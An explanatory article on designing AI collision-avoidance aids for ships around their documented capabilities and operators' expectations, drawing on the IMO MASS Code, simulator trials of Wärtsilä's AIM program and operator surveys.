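# Designing AI navigation aids around what they can do and what operators expect

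## What an AI navigation aid does and what is left to the operator

An AI navigation aid is software that senses a vehicle's surroundings, estimates the risk of collision or grounding, and proposes or carries out a route or manoeuvre. Ships, cars and aircraft use different forms of these aids. The operator is the person responsible for the vehicle while the aid is running, and may be on a ship's bridge, in a driver's seat or at a screen ashore. On most ships the operator is the officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation for a few hours at a time and answers to the master, the ship's captain.

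The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code, in May 2026. Its text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The code covers cargo ships and took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). A binding version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

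An aid that only gives advice may fall outside the Code. According to the Code's preamble, "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS", and the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, decides whether the Code applies to a given ship. The chapters on navigation and human oversight are still useful for judging simpler aids because they describe in some detail what a person in charge must be able to do.

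### One encounter in four stages

In this invented example, a coastal cargo ship is travelling at 15 knots at night (a knot is one nautical mile, or 1,852 metres, per hour). The ship's aid proposes course changes, and the officer of the watch accepts or rejects them. A small motor vessel is approaching nearly head-on at 12 knots, so the two close at 27 knots. If the aid detects the small vessel at six nautical miles, the ships will meet 13 minutes and 20 seconds later.

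IMO's MASS Code divides any "control action" into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and implementing the decision. For a navigation aid, these four stages become detecting, assessing risk, planning and acting.

Detection begins with radar, which sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. Each echo gives the distance and direction of the object that reflected it, and a series of echoes lets the aid work out another vessel's course and speed. Radar works in darkness and fog, but a small wooden or fibreglass hull returns a weak echo, which reflections from waves can hide.

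The second main source is the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed. AIS shows only vessels that transmit. IMO's safety convention, SOLAS, requires it on all passenger ships, on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, and on other cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards. The small vessel in the example is well below these limits and carries no transponder, so the aid has to find it by radar and camera. The accuracy of AIS data also depends on the sender's equipment and honesty. IMO's amendments of May 2026 allow a successor system from 2028, partly because IMO expects the new system's message authentication to make false messages harder to send.

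Designers of autonomous ships add more sensors. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), a survey of 100 studies, lists day and night cameras, laser ranging, sound detectors and weather instruments. Software then merges the readings into one set of tracked objects, a step known as sensor fusion. An error in this step affects every later one, so a vessel that the software fails to track gets no risk assessment.

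To assess risk, the aid computes the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if both continue as predicted, and the time until they reach it. Let **r** be the other vessel's position relative to the ship and **v** its velocity relative to the ship. Then:

time to CPA = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

CPA = the length of **r** + **v** × (time to CPA)

Suppose the small vessel's track lies a tenth of a nautical mile to one side of the ship's. The closest point of approach (CPA) is then about 185 metres, far below any limit an officer would set in open water, so the aid reports a risk of collision.

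The formula is simple, but its inputs are estimates. The small vessel covers about 2.7 nautical miles in the 13 minutes before the meeting, so an error of three degrees in its estimated course shifts its predicted position by about 260 metres when the vessels pass, enough to put it on the wrong side of the ship. The calculation also assumes that neither vessel turns, but a small boat can turn in seconds.

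Planning starts from the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on and risk colliding, each must turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. Vessels must also act in ample time and, where circumstances allow, turn far enough for the other vessel to notice.

The aid then has to check the electronic chart to see whether the ship has room to turn. The chart shows the ship's position over depths, rocks, traffic lanes and the planned route. IMO included this check in the Code, under which avoiding one collision should not create another situation with an intolerable risk, such as a grounding.

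In the example, the aid proposes a turn of 30 degrees to starboard. If the small vessel held its course and the ship could turn instantly, a turn at six nautical miles would increase the passing distance to about 1.7 nautical miles. The same turn would give just under 0.9 nautical miles if made at three miles, and less than 0.3 (roughly 530 metres) if made at one mile. The real distances would be smaller because a loaded cargo ship takes time to respond to its rudder. A correct proposal therefore becomes less useful the longer the officer takes to consider it.

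In the last stage, a person or a machine moves the rudder. On the hypothetical ship, the officer presses a button to accept the turn, the autopilot turns the ship, and the aid keeps tracking the small vessel until it is past and clear.

### Aids that advise, act under supervision or act alone

An aid of this kind advises the officer. It detects, assesses and plans, and the officer acts. With a small software change, the same aid could make the turn itself while the officer watches and can stop it, which is action under supervision. Some designers call such an aid a teammate, but others dispute the word. An aid that acts alone goes through all four stages without anyone watching continuously, as long as it stays inside its operating envelope, the conditions its makers designed it for.

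These arrangements leave different jobs to the person. An officer who must approve each turn has a reason to look at the traffic every time, while a supervisor has to decide to look without that prompt. Zhang and colleagues further distinguish two roles in supervising ships from shore. A backup operator follows the incoming information and decides whether to step in, whereas a "passive-control" operator stands by until the system requests help and then has to build up a picture of the traffic from almost nothing.

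Engineers have tried to put these arrangements on a scale since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels between fully manual and fully automatic control. IMO settled on four degrees of ship autonomy in 2018 and refined them in 2021:

- a ship with automated processes and decision support;
- a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board;
- a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board;
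- a fully autonomous ship.

SAE International, an engineers' association, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the driver supervises at all times, even when the car both steers and controls its speed. At level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, the car can bring itself to safety within those conditions if nobody responds, and at level 5 it is no longer limited to set conditions.

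The driving levels are more informative for a designer than IMO's degrees because they define what the person must be ready to do. IMO's degrees depend largely on where the crew is. The cargo ship in the example belongs to the first degree. If its aid began to steer by itself, the officer's work would change a great deal, but the ship would probably stay in the first degree as long as a crew remained on board ready to take control.

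IMO's MASS Code takes a different approach and does not define degrees of autonomy. It treats voyage planning, situational awareness, collision avoidance and route execution as separate functions, any of which may be autonomous while people carry out the others, and it lets this division change between phases of a voyage. The ship's documents should record who or what carries out each function, who supervises it and from where. Dividing the work by function is closer to how aids work in practice, but it gives the operator more to keep track of, because who or what is steering can change between the open passage and the harbour approach an hour later.

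Under any of these arrangements, a human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, and the people managing its operation should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. The legal scholar Friedman (2026), working from a late draft in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, objects that this seems to contradict the Code's definition of autonomy as operation without human intervention. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The adopted text keeps both provisions, which can be reconciled in principle because a system may determine an action without help while a person retains the power to stop it. Her objection is stronger as a description of the operator's position, since the Code leaves a person answerable for decisions they took no part in.

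### What the operator has to keep in mind

To take over usefully, an operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Zhang and colleagues and the MASS Code both use this definition.

Each part can fail separately. The officer on the cargo ship may miss a faint white light ahead. He may see it but misunderstand it, because at a distance the masthead light of an approaching boat and the stern light of one going away are both white. If he takes the small vessel for a slower one on the same course, he will expect to close at three knots and reach it in two hours, when the ship will actually reach it in 13 minutes. Or he may understand the encounter but fail to foresee that a turn to starboard will take the ship towards a shoal. A louder alarm would help with the first failure but do very little for the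 other two.

An aid complicates matters by adding a second picture of the traffic. Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should itself analyse the surroundings and predict how they will develop, so its picture of the encounter can differ from the officer's. Zhang and colleagues report from earlier work that such differences increase mental stress and impair decisions. The officer then has to work out, under time pressure, both where the small vessel is and why the aid's display disagrees with the view from the window.

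The usual argument for automation is that people are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues repeat an estimate that human error accounts for 89 to 96 per cent of collisions. Such figures come from accidents, so they leave out the encounters in which an officer noticed something odd and prevented one. They also do not show that an automated ship would have avoided the same collisions.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, questioned this reasoning in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable tries to automate the operator away, but can automate only the tasks that are well enough understood. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the rare and difficult cases that the designer could not automate.

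Automation also removes the practice that would prepare operators for those cases. Manual skill declines without use, and so does knowledge of what normally happens next, which operators acquire by controlling a process and seeing it respond. Operators are left to monitor the system instead, and Bainbridge pointed to vigilance research in which even motivated people could not watch a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happened on it. She concluded that operators of highly automated systems need more training than their predecessors, and that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most, since they practise least.

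On the cargo ship, the aid would propose sensible turns for hundreds of ordinary encounters over a year, and the officer would accept them. When a vessel with a weak echo and no AIS signal approached, the aid would not have a good proposal, and the officer would have a year's less practice in judging an approaching vessel by eye.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument from process control and psychology, with no measurements from ships, and it does not prove that automation makes navigation more dangerous overall. If an aid handles ordinary traffic better than a tired officer does, it could prevent more collisions than the loss of practice causes. The argument does establish that a designer cannot count the operator as a safeguard merely because the operator is present. Later researchers have not solved this problem, and Barry Strauch's 2018 review of the paper's influence is subtitled "Still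 Unresolved After All These Years". IMO acknowledged part of the problem in 2026, with provisions that watchkeeping duties should maintain attentiveness and that crews and remote operators should drill together for system failures, but the Code's training provisions set no minimum amount of manual practice.

### Three questions for the operator

The design problem comes down to whether an operator can answer three questions at any moment of a voyage.

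To judge whether the aid can handle the situation, the officer on the cargo ship has to know that it may detect small vessels without AIS late or miss them altogether, and has to recognise that tonight's waters are full of such vessels. Trusting or distrusting the aid in general is not enough to make that judgement.

*What is it doing now?* An empty patch of screen ahead of the ship could mean that the aid has searched and found nothing, that it has dismissed an echo as a wave, or that the camera has failed. If the aid can also steer, the officer needs to know whether a proposed turn is waiting for approval or already under way.

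*Can I take control in time?* Under the Code, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control, and the means of overriding an autonomous navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and immediate in effect. IMO did not specify how many seconds are "ample", which depends on the geometry of the encounter. At a closing speed of 27 knots, the two vessels get more than 800 metres closer for each minute the officer spends working out what the display means.

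## Stating what the aid can and cannot do

An officer can judge whether an aid will cope with the traffic only if its makers have written down its limits. A capability statement records what the aid can detect, predict, plan and carry out, in which conditions and how well. Interface designers need this statement before they draw a screen, because the aid's capabilities determine which warnings are possible and which dangers the officer must remember without help.

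The statement "detects a fibreglass boat under 12 metres long at three nautical miles, in clear weather, in 95 of 100 approaches" lets a designer calculate how long the officer of the cargo ship has before meeting a small boat. At a closing speed of 27 knots, the officer has at least 6 minutes and 40 seconds in 95 of 100 approaches, and less in the other 5. A designer can't calculate this from "detects obstacles and complies with the COLREGs", which doesn't specify an object, distance or weather.

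The statement begins with the operating envelope, which engineers also call the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions the aid is designed for. For a ship, it covers the waters, traffic, visibility, rain, waves, the ship's own speed and the sensors that must be running. The crew or the aid should be able to check each limit during the voyage, so a traffic limit should be written as, for example, "no more than four vessels within six miles" rather than "moderate traffic". An aid can also fail inside its envelope, so the statement needs figures for how well it performs there.

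### Failures at each stage

Small craft are the first problem in detection because they return weak radar echoes. Cameras can partly compensate, but *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), a paper on certifying autonomous ships, notes that glare, reflections and spray can degrade them.

In heavy rain, a radar-based aid detects a small boat later, and its first estimate of the boat's course is worse. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, modelled the effects of distance and rain on radar for a simulator that Texas A&M University runs with the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships. In their equation, the ratio of echo strength to receiver noise falls with the fourth power of distance, so a boat at three miles returns 1/81 of the echo it would return at one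 mile. Rain and fog absorb part of what remains. The typical error in measured distance and speed grows with the inverse square root of the ratio, so rain that cuts the ratio to a quarter doubles the error. The equation leaves out echoes from raindrops and waves, which can also hide a boat, so makers should measure detection distances in real rain instead of calculating them.

Software can also discard a boat that the sensors picked up. Tracking programs usually apply a land mask, a map of areas whose echoes they ignore, so that piers do not fill the display. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) points out that these masks are often too coarse near a quay. A moored boat inside the masked area can cast off into a ferry's path without appearing as a vessel.

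AIS has gaps among larger ships too. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) examined satellite images of the waters off Khor Fakkan, in the United Arab Emirates, from 30 October to 1 November 2025. So many ships were not broadcasting that AIS could not be used to check the results. Vessels that do transmit can also mislead an aid. Crews enter the vessel's name and type by hand, and *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) describes both entries as unreliable in practice. Type matters because a power-driven vessel normally has to keep clear of one that is fishing or under sail, and radar does not show a vessel's type.

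Satellite positioning can fail in two ways. A jammer transmits noise that overwhelms the faint satellite signal, and the receiver loses its position. A spoofer transmits imitation signals, and the receiver keeps reporting a wrong position. On the cargo ship, either failure would make the chart check unreliable, along with any warning of a shoal to starboard. A CPA computed from radar would still be usable, because radar measures the other vessel's distance and direction from the ship itself, but one computed from AIS might not be, because it compares two satellite positions.

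The weak point of the next stage, risk assessment, is that the CPA formula assumes steady course and speed. A safety margin is a partial remedy. In *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) enlarge the set of velocities that their planner rules out by the largest expected error in the other vessel's position and velocity. This protects the ship against imprecise measurements, but a boat that turns sharply after the calculation can still exceed the margin.

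Planning fails differently when several vessels are close, because a planner that deals with them one at a time can turn away from the first into the path of the second. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a deliberately simple system of this kind in simulation. It scored each nearby vessel for risk and responded to the highest-scoring one with half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. A learning program, rewarded for causing collisions, steered two other ships by choosing up to five new waypoints for each.

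The system collided in 68 of 100 traffic cases, and five separately trained versions of the attacking program averaged 66.8 collisions. Because the other ships were steering for a collision, these figures do not estimate the risk in ordinary traffic. The tests do provide specific encounters that the system cannot handle, which the writer of a capability statement needs. When Sitorus and colleagues changed the system's turn from starboard to port, the original attacker succeeded in only 19 cases. After further training against both versions, it succeeded in 55. The drop to 19 occurred largely because the attacker had been trained against a different version, so a maker who changes an aid and reruns the old tests can get a misleadingly good result.

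The last stage, action, depends on what happens after the officer presses "accept". *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 version of Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a decision-support program from the Finnish company Wärtsilä. If the autopilot is following a route, accepting a course change makes the ship turn. After accepting a speed change, however, the officer normally has to slow the ship by hand. A capability statement should spell out such differences, because an officer used to the ship turning automatically could easily wait for it to slow automatically too.

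### Why the COLREGs resist coding

Parts of the COLREGs translate well into geometry. Patil and colleagues' planner has three settings for each vessel it must avoid: manoeuvre to starboard, manoeuvre to port, or, where the rules require neither, take the side that better fits the ship's current velocity. A planner may then rank the permitted manoeuvres with a cost function, a formula that weighs aims such as safety and delay.

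Rule 8 is harder to program. It requires action to be "positive", taken in "ample time" and consistent with "good seamanship", as far as circumstances allow, but it defines none of these terms numerically. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that "safe distance" and "shall give way" also still lacked standard quantitative definitions. They describe one attempt to address this with fuzzy logic, which grades a condition from 0 to 1 instead of treating it as true or false. The program combines graded distances, speeds and manoeuvring ability into advice such as "slightly adjust" or "strongly avoid". This makes vague terms computable, but a programmer still has to decide where each grade begins.

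AIM leaves much of the decision about "ample time" to the officer, who sets a minimum CPA and how long before the closest approach AIM should propose a manoeuvre. A longer time produces an earlier proposal with a smaller turn, but a later, larger turn may also satisfy Rule 8. Ships' actual behaviour does not establish a single correct time either. Weber and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of AIS data from Norwegian waters, in which ships on average acted about 18 to 20 minutes before the closest approach and passed about 0.6 nautical miles apart, but both figures varied widely.

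Even a precise rule can cause trouble if people apply it less precisely than a program does. An overtaking vessel must keep clear of the vessel it is overtaking. In a crossing, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear. A program calculates which case applies from the angle between the vessels. When that angle is close to the boundary between the two cases, an officer may judge it differently and reach a different conclusion about which vessel has to move.

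### How the Chalmers project compared navigators with an algorithm

Weber's team at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg ran the trials in November and December 2020. Nineteen Swedish navigators, including seven final-year students, used three linked simulator bridges. The three scenarios, set off Anholt, Fehmarn and Halland, each involved three ships in calm weather and good visibility. The navigators sailed some scenarios with AIM and others without it, and never repeated a scenario.

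Before each run, they had about ten minutes to write down which ship they would act for, what they would do and what they expected the other two ships to do. The run lasted about 25 minutes. Weber and colleagues compared the written plans with AIM's opening proposals and with the tracks the ships followed. They set AIM to a CPA of 0.5 nautical miles and a time of 24 minutes, partly so that a proposal would appear as soon as the exercise began.

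| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Ship for which the navigator and AIM planned to act | 44 of 56 (79%) |
| Navigator's own plan and AIM's first proposal | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| Manoeuvre expected of another ship and AIM's first proposal for that ship | 56 of 110 (51%) |
| Manoeuvre expected of another ship and what its navigator did | 67 of 109 (61%) |

Of the 40 matching plans, only 17 were nearly identical to AIM's proposal. The other 23 used the same type of manoeuvre, but the navigator might make it later and therefore more sharply, so much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as ample time. The navigators also predicted one another rather poorly, so AIM's 51 per cent is not as poor as it appears. Wrong predictions led to no unsafe situations, because people adjusted as the encounter developed.

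The Halland scenario shows the trouble with "good seamanship". Ship Alpha was overtaking Charlie, 2.9 miles away, while Bravo approached head-on from 12.3 miles. Alpha had land to starboard. AIM first proposed that Alpha turn to port, away from land and around Charlie. It proposed that Bravo turn to starboard, as the head-on rule requires. If both ships had followed these proposals, they would have headed towards the same side and might have created a new crossing situation.

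It is hard to say which proposal was wrong. The head-on rule arguably does not yet apply at 12 miles, and keeping away from land is sensible. Most of the navigators appeared to choose a different solution, in which Alpha overtook Charlie on the port side and relied on Bravo to turn far enough to starboard to leave room for both. Weber and colleagues note that this might break the COLREGs, and ask whether anyone should program it. A program that followed the rules more strictly would be easier to defend, but other officers might find it harder to anticipate.

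The navigators all agreed that an algorithm cannot have seamanship, although each defined the word differently. This was an opinion about algorithms in general, which the trials did not test. The 73 per cent figure measures agreement with navigators, who can be wrong, so it does not show how safe AIM is. The trials ran AIM on AIS data without radar, compared only its opening proposals, and did not include successive encounters. Wärtsilä intended AIM for the open sea, but the trials took place closer to land. Five years later, Zhang and colleagues still considered proving that a program applies the COLREGs reliably a major unsolved problem.

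Wärtsilä did not disclose AIM's algorithms in any detail to the Chalmers researchers. An interface designer who buys a planner from another company may not be told how it works in detail either, and will then have to find its limits by testing it.

### Limits the aid can detect and limits it cannot

When AIM cannot find a manoeuvre that keeps the chosen CPA, it reduces the CPA and notifies the officer. The planner by Patil and colleagues slows the ship to a stop if no velocity satisfies all its constraints. Both programs can respond because the failure appears in their own calculations. A wooden boat that returns no usable echo causes no such failure, and the display looks the same as it would over empty water.

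| Part of the work | Limits an aid can detect | Limits it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vessels | A camera stops sending images; rain exceeds a set rate | A boat returns no usable echo and carries no AIS |
| Fixing the ship's position | The satellite signal disappears; the satellite position disagrees with radar distances to the coast | A spoofed position agrees with everything else the aid measures |
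| Predicting movement | A tracked vessel leaves its predicted path | A vessel is about to turn |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | No turn achieves the required CPA | The other officer expects a different solution |

Only the limits in the middle column can trigger a warning, and only if the makers build the necessary check. If there is no warning, the officer can therefore conclude only that no check has failed, not that the way ahead is clear.

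Designers can shorten the right-hand column somewhat by measuring a cause of a failure instead of the failure itself. For example, the aid cannot detect that it has missed a boat, but it can measure rain and display the shorter detection distance in that rain. For the remaining failures, the makers can narrow the operating envelope or lower the permitted speed, and they can train officers to expect the failures.

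Writing "the officer keeps a lookout" beside each remaining gap is not enough, because a designer would be unwise to count on the officer noticing everything. *When appearance and motion disagree* cites a security-camera simulation in which two-thirds of operators missed a conspicuous event in the area they were attending to, and experienced staff did no better than novices. The proportion may be different on a ship's bridge, which offers a better view than a bank of screens.

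### Why one reliability figure misleads

Suppose the makers test an aid in 1,000 encounters. Of these, 900 are simple, with one other vessel in open water, and the aid handles 99 per cent of them correctly. The other 100 are complex, with several vessels or little room, and it handles 80 per cent of them correctly.

| Encounters | Number | Handled correctly | Errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple | 900 | 891 (99%) | 9 |
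| Complex | 100 | 80 (80%) | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 971 (97.1%) | 29 |

The average of 97.1 per cent implies about one error in 34 encounters, but the officer faces one in 100 on a quiet passage and one in five in difficult traffic. Twenty of the 29 errors fall in the complex tenth of encounters. An officer who mostly meets simple encounters will also have little experience from which to judge how far performance drops in complex ones.

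The average also changes with the route. On a harbour approach where half the encounters are complex, the same aid would handle 89.5 per cent correctly. A maker can also raise the average without improving the aid in complex encounters, where help is most needed. Cutting the errors in simple encounters from nine to one raises the average to 97.9 per cent but leaves all 20 complex errors in place.

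Older research gives little help with the complex group. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 132 papers published between 2010 and 2020. Only 48 per cent of the papers applied the COLREGs, and 82 per cent involved a single other ship. Researchers tested their algorithm in simulation on 1 to 12 scenarios in 86 papers and used a real or model boat in three. The rest reported no testing. An aid that fails one in five complex encounters would get through 12 randomly chosen ones without an error about 7 per cent of the time, and through four about 41 per cent of the time.

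Tests have since become more demanding, as in the 100 cases with hostile traffic, but the 2026 work by Sitorus and Patil and their colleagues still took place in simulation. A capability statement should therefore give results separately for each type of encounter, with the number of trials and whether they took place at sea or in simulation.

### A sample capability statement

The following statement is for the aid on the cargo ship. All its figures are invented.

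| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Coastal and open waters, at least two miles from any harbour entrance. No more than four vessels within six miles. Waves up to 2.5 metres. Maximum speed 15 knots, or 8 knots in heavy rain (over 10 millimetres an hour). Radar, cameras, rain gauge and satellite receiver all working. The aid sounds an alert when it measures a breach of any of these limits. |
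| Small craft without AIS | The aid detects boats under 12 metres at **3 nautical miles in clear weather** and **1 nautical mile in heavy rain**, in 95 of 100 approaches (200 sea trials in each condition). It detects the others later or not at all, and gives no warning that it has missed them. |
| Ship's position | The aid sounds an alert if the satellite signal fails, or if radar distances to the coast disagree with it by more than 0.1 miles. Out of radar range of land, it cannot detect a false position. |
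| Prediction | The aid assumes that other vessels hold their course and speed. It recalculates every ten seconds and highlights a vessel that turns by more than ten degrees. It cannot foresee a turn. |
| Proposed turns | The aid applies the head-on, crossing and overtaking rules and aims for a CPA of 0.5 miles. In simulation, its proposals were correct in 99% of 900 simple encounters and 80% of 100 complex ones. If no turn achieves 0.5 miles, it displays the best CPA available. It does not predict informal arrangements between ships. |
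| Action | When the officer accepts a turn, the autopilot carries it out. The aid never changes the ship's speed. |
| Officer's part | Look out for small craft at all times, including when the display is empty. Compare every proposal with the view outside and the chart. Reduce speed before entering heavy rain. |

The small motor vessel in the earlier encounter appeared at six miles, twice the distance in the statement. An aid may well show a vessel at that distance on a good night, but the designer has to plan for the distance the makers can support with trials.

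Heavy rain leaves much less time. At 15 knots, the officer would have 2 minutes and 13 seconds from detection at one mile until the vessels meet. Slowing to 8 knots reduces the closing speed to 20 knots and gives the officer three minutes, which is why the statement ties speed to rain. If the officer needs one minute to understand the display, that is 15 per cent of the available time in clear weather and a third of it in heavy rain, even at the lower speed.

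## Finding out what operators expect

An officer acts on what he believes the aid can do, whether or not he has read the capability statement. Suppose he believes it shows every small boat within three miles, but the statement gives a range of one mile in heavy rain. Even with the ship slowed to 8 knots, a boat he expects to see on the display could stay off it for another six minutes. If the designer learns of this belief before release, he can still act on it.

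General questions rarely uncover such beliefs. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave 90 drivers a short introduction to a car that steers and controls its speed on motorways. When asked about the driver's role, 88 correctly chose the answer that drivers must watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. Yet some of the same drivers wrongly believed that the system responded to vehicles beside or behind the car. A designer therefore has to ask about particular situations.

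| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Task analysis:** break the job into steps and record what the operator needs, decides and does at each one | Where the aid will fit into the work, and which habits it will meet | Beliefs about an aid that nobody on board has used; rare events |
| **Interviews** | Reasons, worries and the words operators use for the aid | Beliefs that operators do not know they hold; what they would do under pressure |
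| **Scenario questionnaire:** describe situations and ask what the aid will do in each | Specific false beliefs and how common they are | Situations the designer did not think of; actual behaviour |
| **Prediction:** pause a simulation and ask for the aid's next move | Whether operators can anticipate the aid in a developing encounter | Whether a correct prediction has a correct reason behind it |

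### Observing and interviewing officers

A task analysis of the cargo ship's encounter would list the steps from first noticing the small vessel to returning to the planned route. Drawing up the list on a working bridge is better than working from the company's manual. In *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support*, Aylward (2022) found gaps between how designers and managers intend navigation to be done and how people do it. The thesis was based on work with 65 bridge officers and 16 operators of shore-based traffic services.

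For *Human-Machine Interaction Challenges for Bridge Operations in Large Passenger Ships*, Man, Brorsson and Björndal (2023), from the engineering company ABB, observed and interviewed 13 master mariners on two Baltic ferries and also drew on four people working ashore. On one bridge, the officers had put up a cardboard label to remind themselves to switch off the stabilising fins, because the fin controls, made by another manufacturer, were too far from the navigation equipment. Changing course meant using a trackball on a screen, and switching between steering modes took more steps than the officers were used to. Some alarms, including those for closest point of approach (CPA), gave the officers information they already had. Once, the whole bridge crew gathered to locate a false sprinkler alarm.

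Officers on such a bridge will probably treat a new collision aid's alerts like the existing ones. If they have learned to silence CPA alarms because they have usually seen the vessel already, they may silence the new aid's warnings for the same reason.

The officers also told Man and colleagues that they wanted help early enough to make a slight change of course or speed, so that an encounter never reached the point where the COLREGs required action. Some asked for a clear indication of what the automation planned and for defined operating limits. The aid on the cargo ship proposes only turns, so it would disappoint officers who wanted early advice on speed.

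Interviews are more informative once operators have tried the aid. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports what the 19 navigators in the Chalmers team's simulator trials thought of Wärtsilä's AIM program. The navigators completed 33 individual runs with AIM and 30 without it. Afterwards, the three who had sailed together discussed the experience in an interview of about an hour.

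They described AIM as a "buddy", a "co-pilot" and an "option generator". They most valued a function that plays a proposed manoeuvre forward on the chart, which let them see how the encounter might develop and when they could return to their route. They also wanted a traffic overview that included encounters between the other ships, which AIM did not provide because it calculates from its own ship's point of view. Several called it a black box. They liked it anyway, largely because it was easy to use. Designers should not take that as a sign that the operators understood AIM's limits, such as its assumption that every other ship will hold its course and speed.

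First impressions mattered a good deal. If AIM's proposal differed from a navigator's own plan early in a scenario, the navigator tended to dismiss the program, sometimes as potentially dangerous. Navigators seemed more tolerant of later differences if the early proposals agreed with their plan. Both reactions are risky. On the cargo ship, a first week of simple encounters could make an officer too ready to accept the aid's proposal in a complex one.

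These interviews have limits that a designer could avoid. An officer may not want to admit a misunderstanding in front of two colleagues, so adding individual interviews would help. The volunteers were all Swedish men, and before the trials 15 of the 19 were positive about decision support and none was negative. Small groups can also miss a belief. If one officer in ten holds it, there is about a 28 per cent chance that 12 randomly chosen officers will include nobody who does.

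### Asking operators to predict the aid

Singer and Jenness used a questionnaire that would adapt well to ships. They described 18 driving situations and asked drivers whether the system would control the car's speed and keep it in its lane without help. Another eight situations involved a possible collision, such as a deer walking towards the lane. Drivers answered on a scale from "definitely will" to "definitely will not", or said that they had no idea. The researchers could then compare each answer with what the car could do.

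For the cargo ship, the designer would take the situations from the capability statement. One question might read, "It is raining heavily. A fibreglass boat without AIS is two miles ahead. Will the aid show it?" The list should include situations the aid handles well, or officers will soon learn to answer no every time. Officers should answer the questions both before and after they use the aid, because after about 35 minutes of driving, drivers in the experiment had become more confident about some situations that the system could not handle.

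A prediction test applies the same question to a moving encounter. The researcher pauses the simulator just before the aid makes a proposal, hides its display and asks the officer what they would do now and what the aid will do. The officer writes down a direction, a rough size of turn and a time. The simulation then continues, and both see what happens.

The second question is necessary because officers may assume that the aid will do whatever they would do themselves. Suppose 12 officers each make ten predictions and get 90 of the 120 right. This seems respectable until the designer divides the answers:

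| Case | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| The aid proposes what the officer would have done | 84 | 80 (95%) |
| The aid proposes something else | 36 | 10 (28%) |
| All | 120 | 90 (75%) |

The officers in this invented test have mostly been predicting what they themselves would do. They would be surprised whenever the aid's solution differed from theirs, which is when they most need to understand it. Weber's team did not ask the Chalmers navigators to predict what AIM would propose, so the 73 per cent agreement between their plans and its first proposals doesn't show how well they understood the program.

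Some of the pauses should come when the aid is about to do nothing. The simulator could show a boat through the bridge window but no mark for it on the display, and the researcher could ask when the mark will appear. A drawback is that a pause makes officers think about the aid when, on a real watch, they might have been looking elsewhere.

### What the Antwerp survey can and cannot show

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports a more recent survey that covers seafarers' attitudes more broadly. The survey ran online from December 2025 to mid-April 2026, through Antwerp Maritime Academy and its former students. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of those were captains or officers of the watch.

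Each respondent imagined being a master who arrives on the bridge after the officer of the watch has delayed calling for help. They looked at chart and AIS images, then wrote what they noticed and what they would do. They saw the advice only after that, along with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. This order gave the researchers a baseline, as Jirak, Maes and colleagues (2025) explained when they planned the survey in *From Sea to System*. The researchers left questions about age and experience until the end so that these would not affect the answers. After a pilot with ten seafarers, they called the aid a "maritime assistant" to avoid reactions to the term AI.

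The first scenario was a simple encounter with an obvious solution. The second was ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy close by. The researchers prepared the advice themselves rather than using a working aid, and it was correct every time.

After each scenario, respondents rated 11 statements about trust. The scores did not differ significantly between the two scenarios (p = 0.936, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 94 per cent of the time). Respondents generally disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral about positive statements. Jirak and colleagues describe this trust as stable and moderately favourable.

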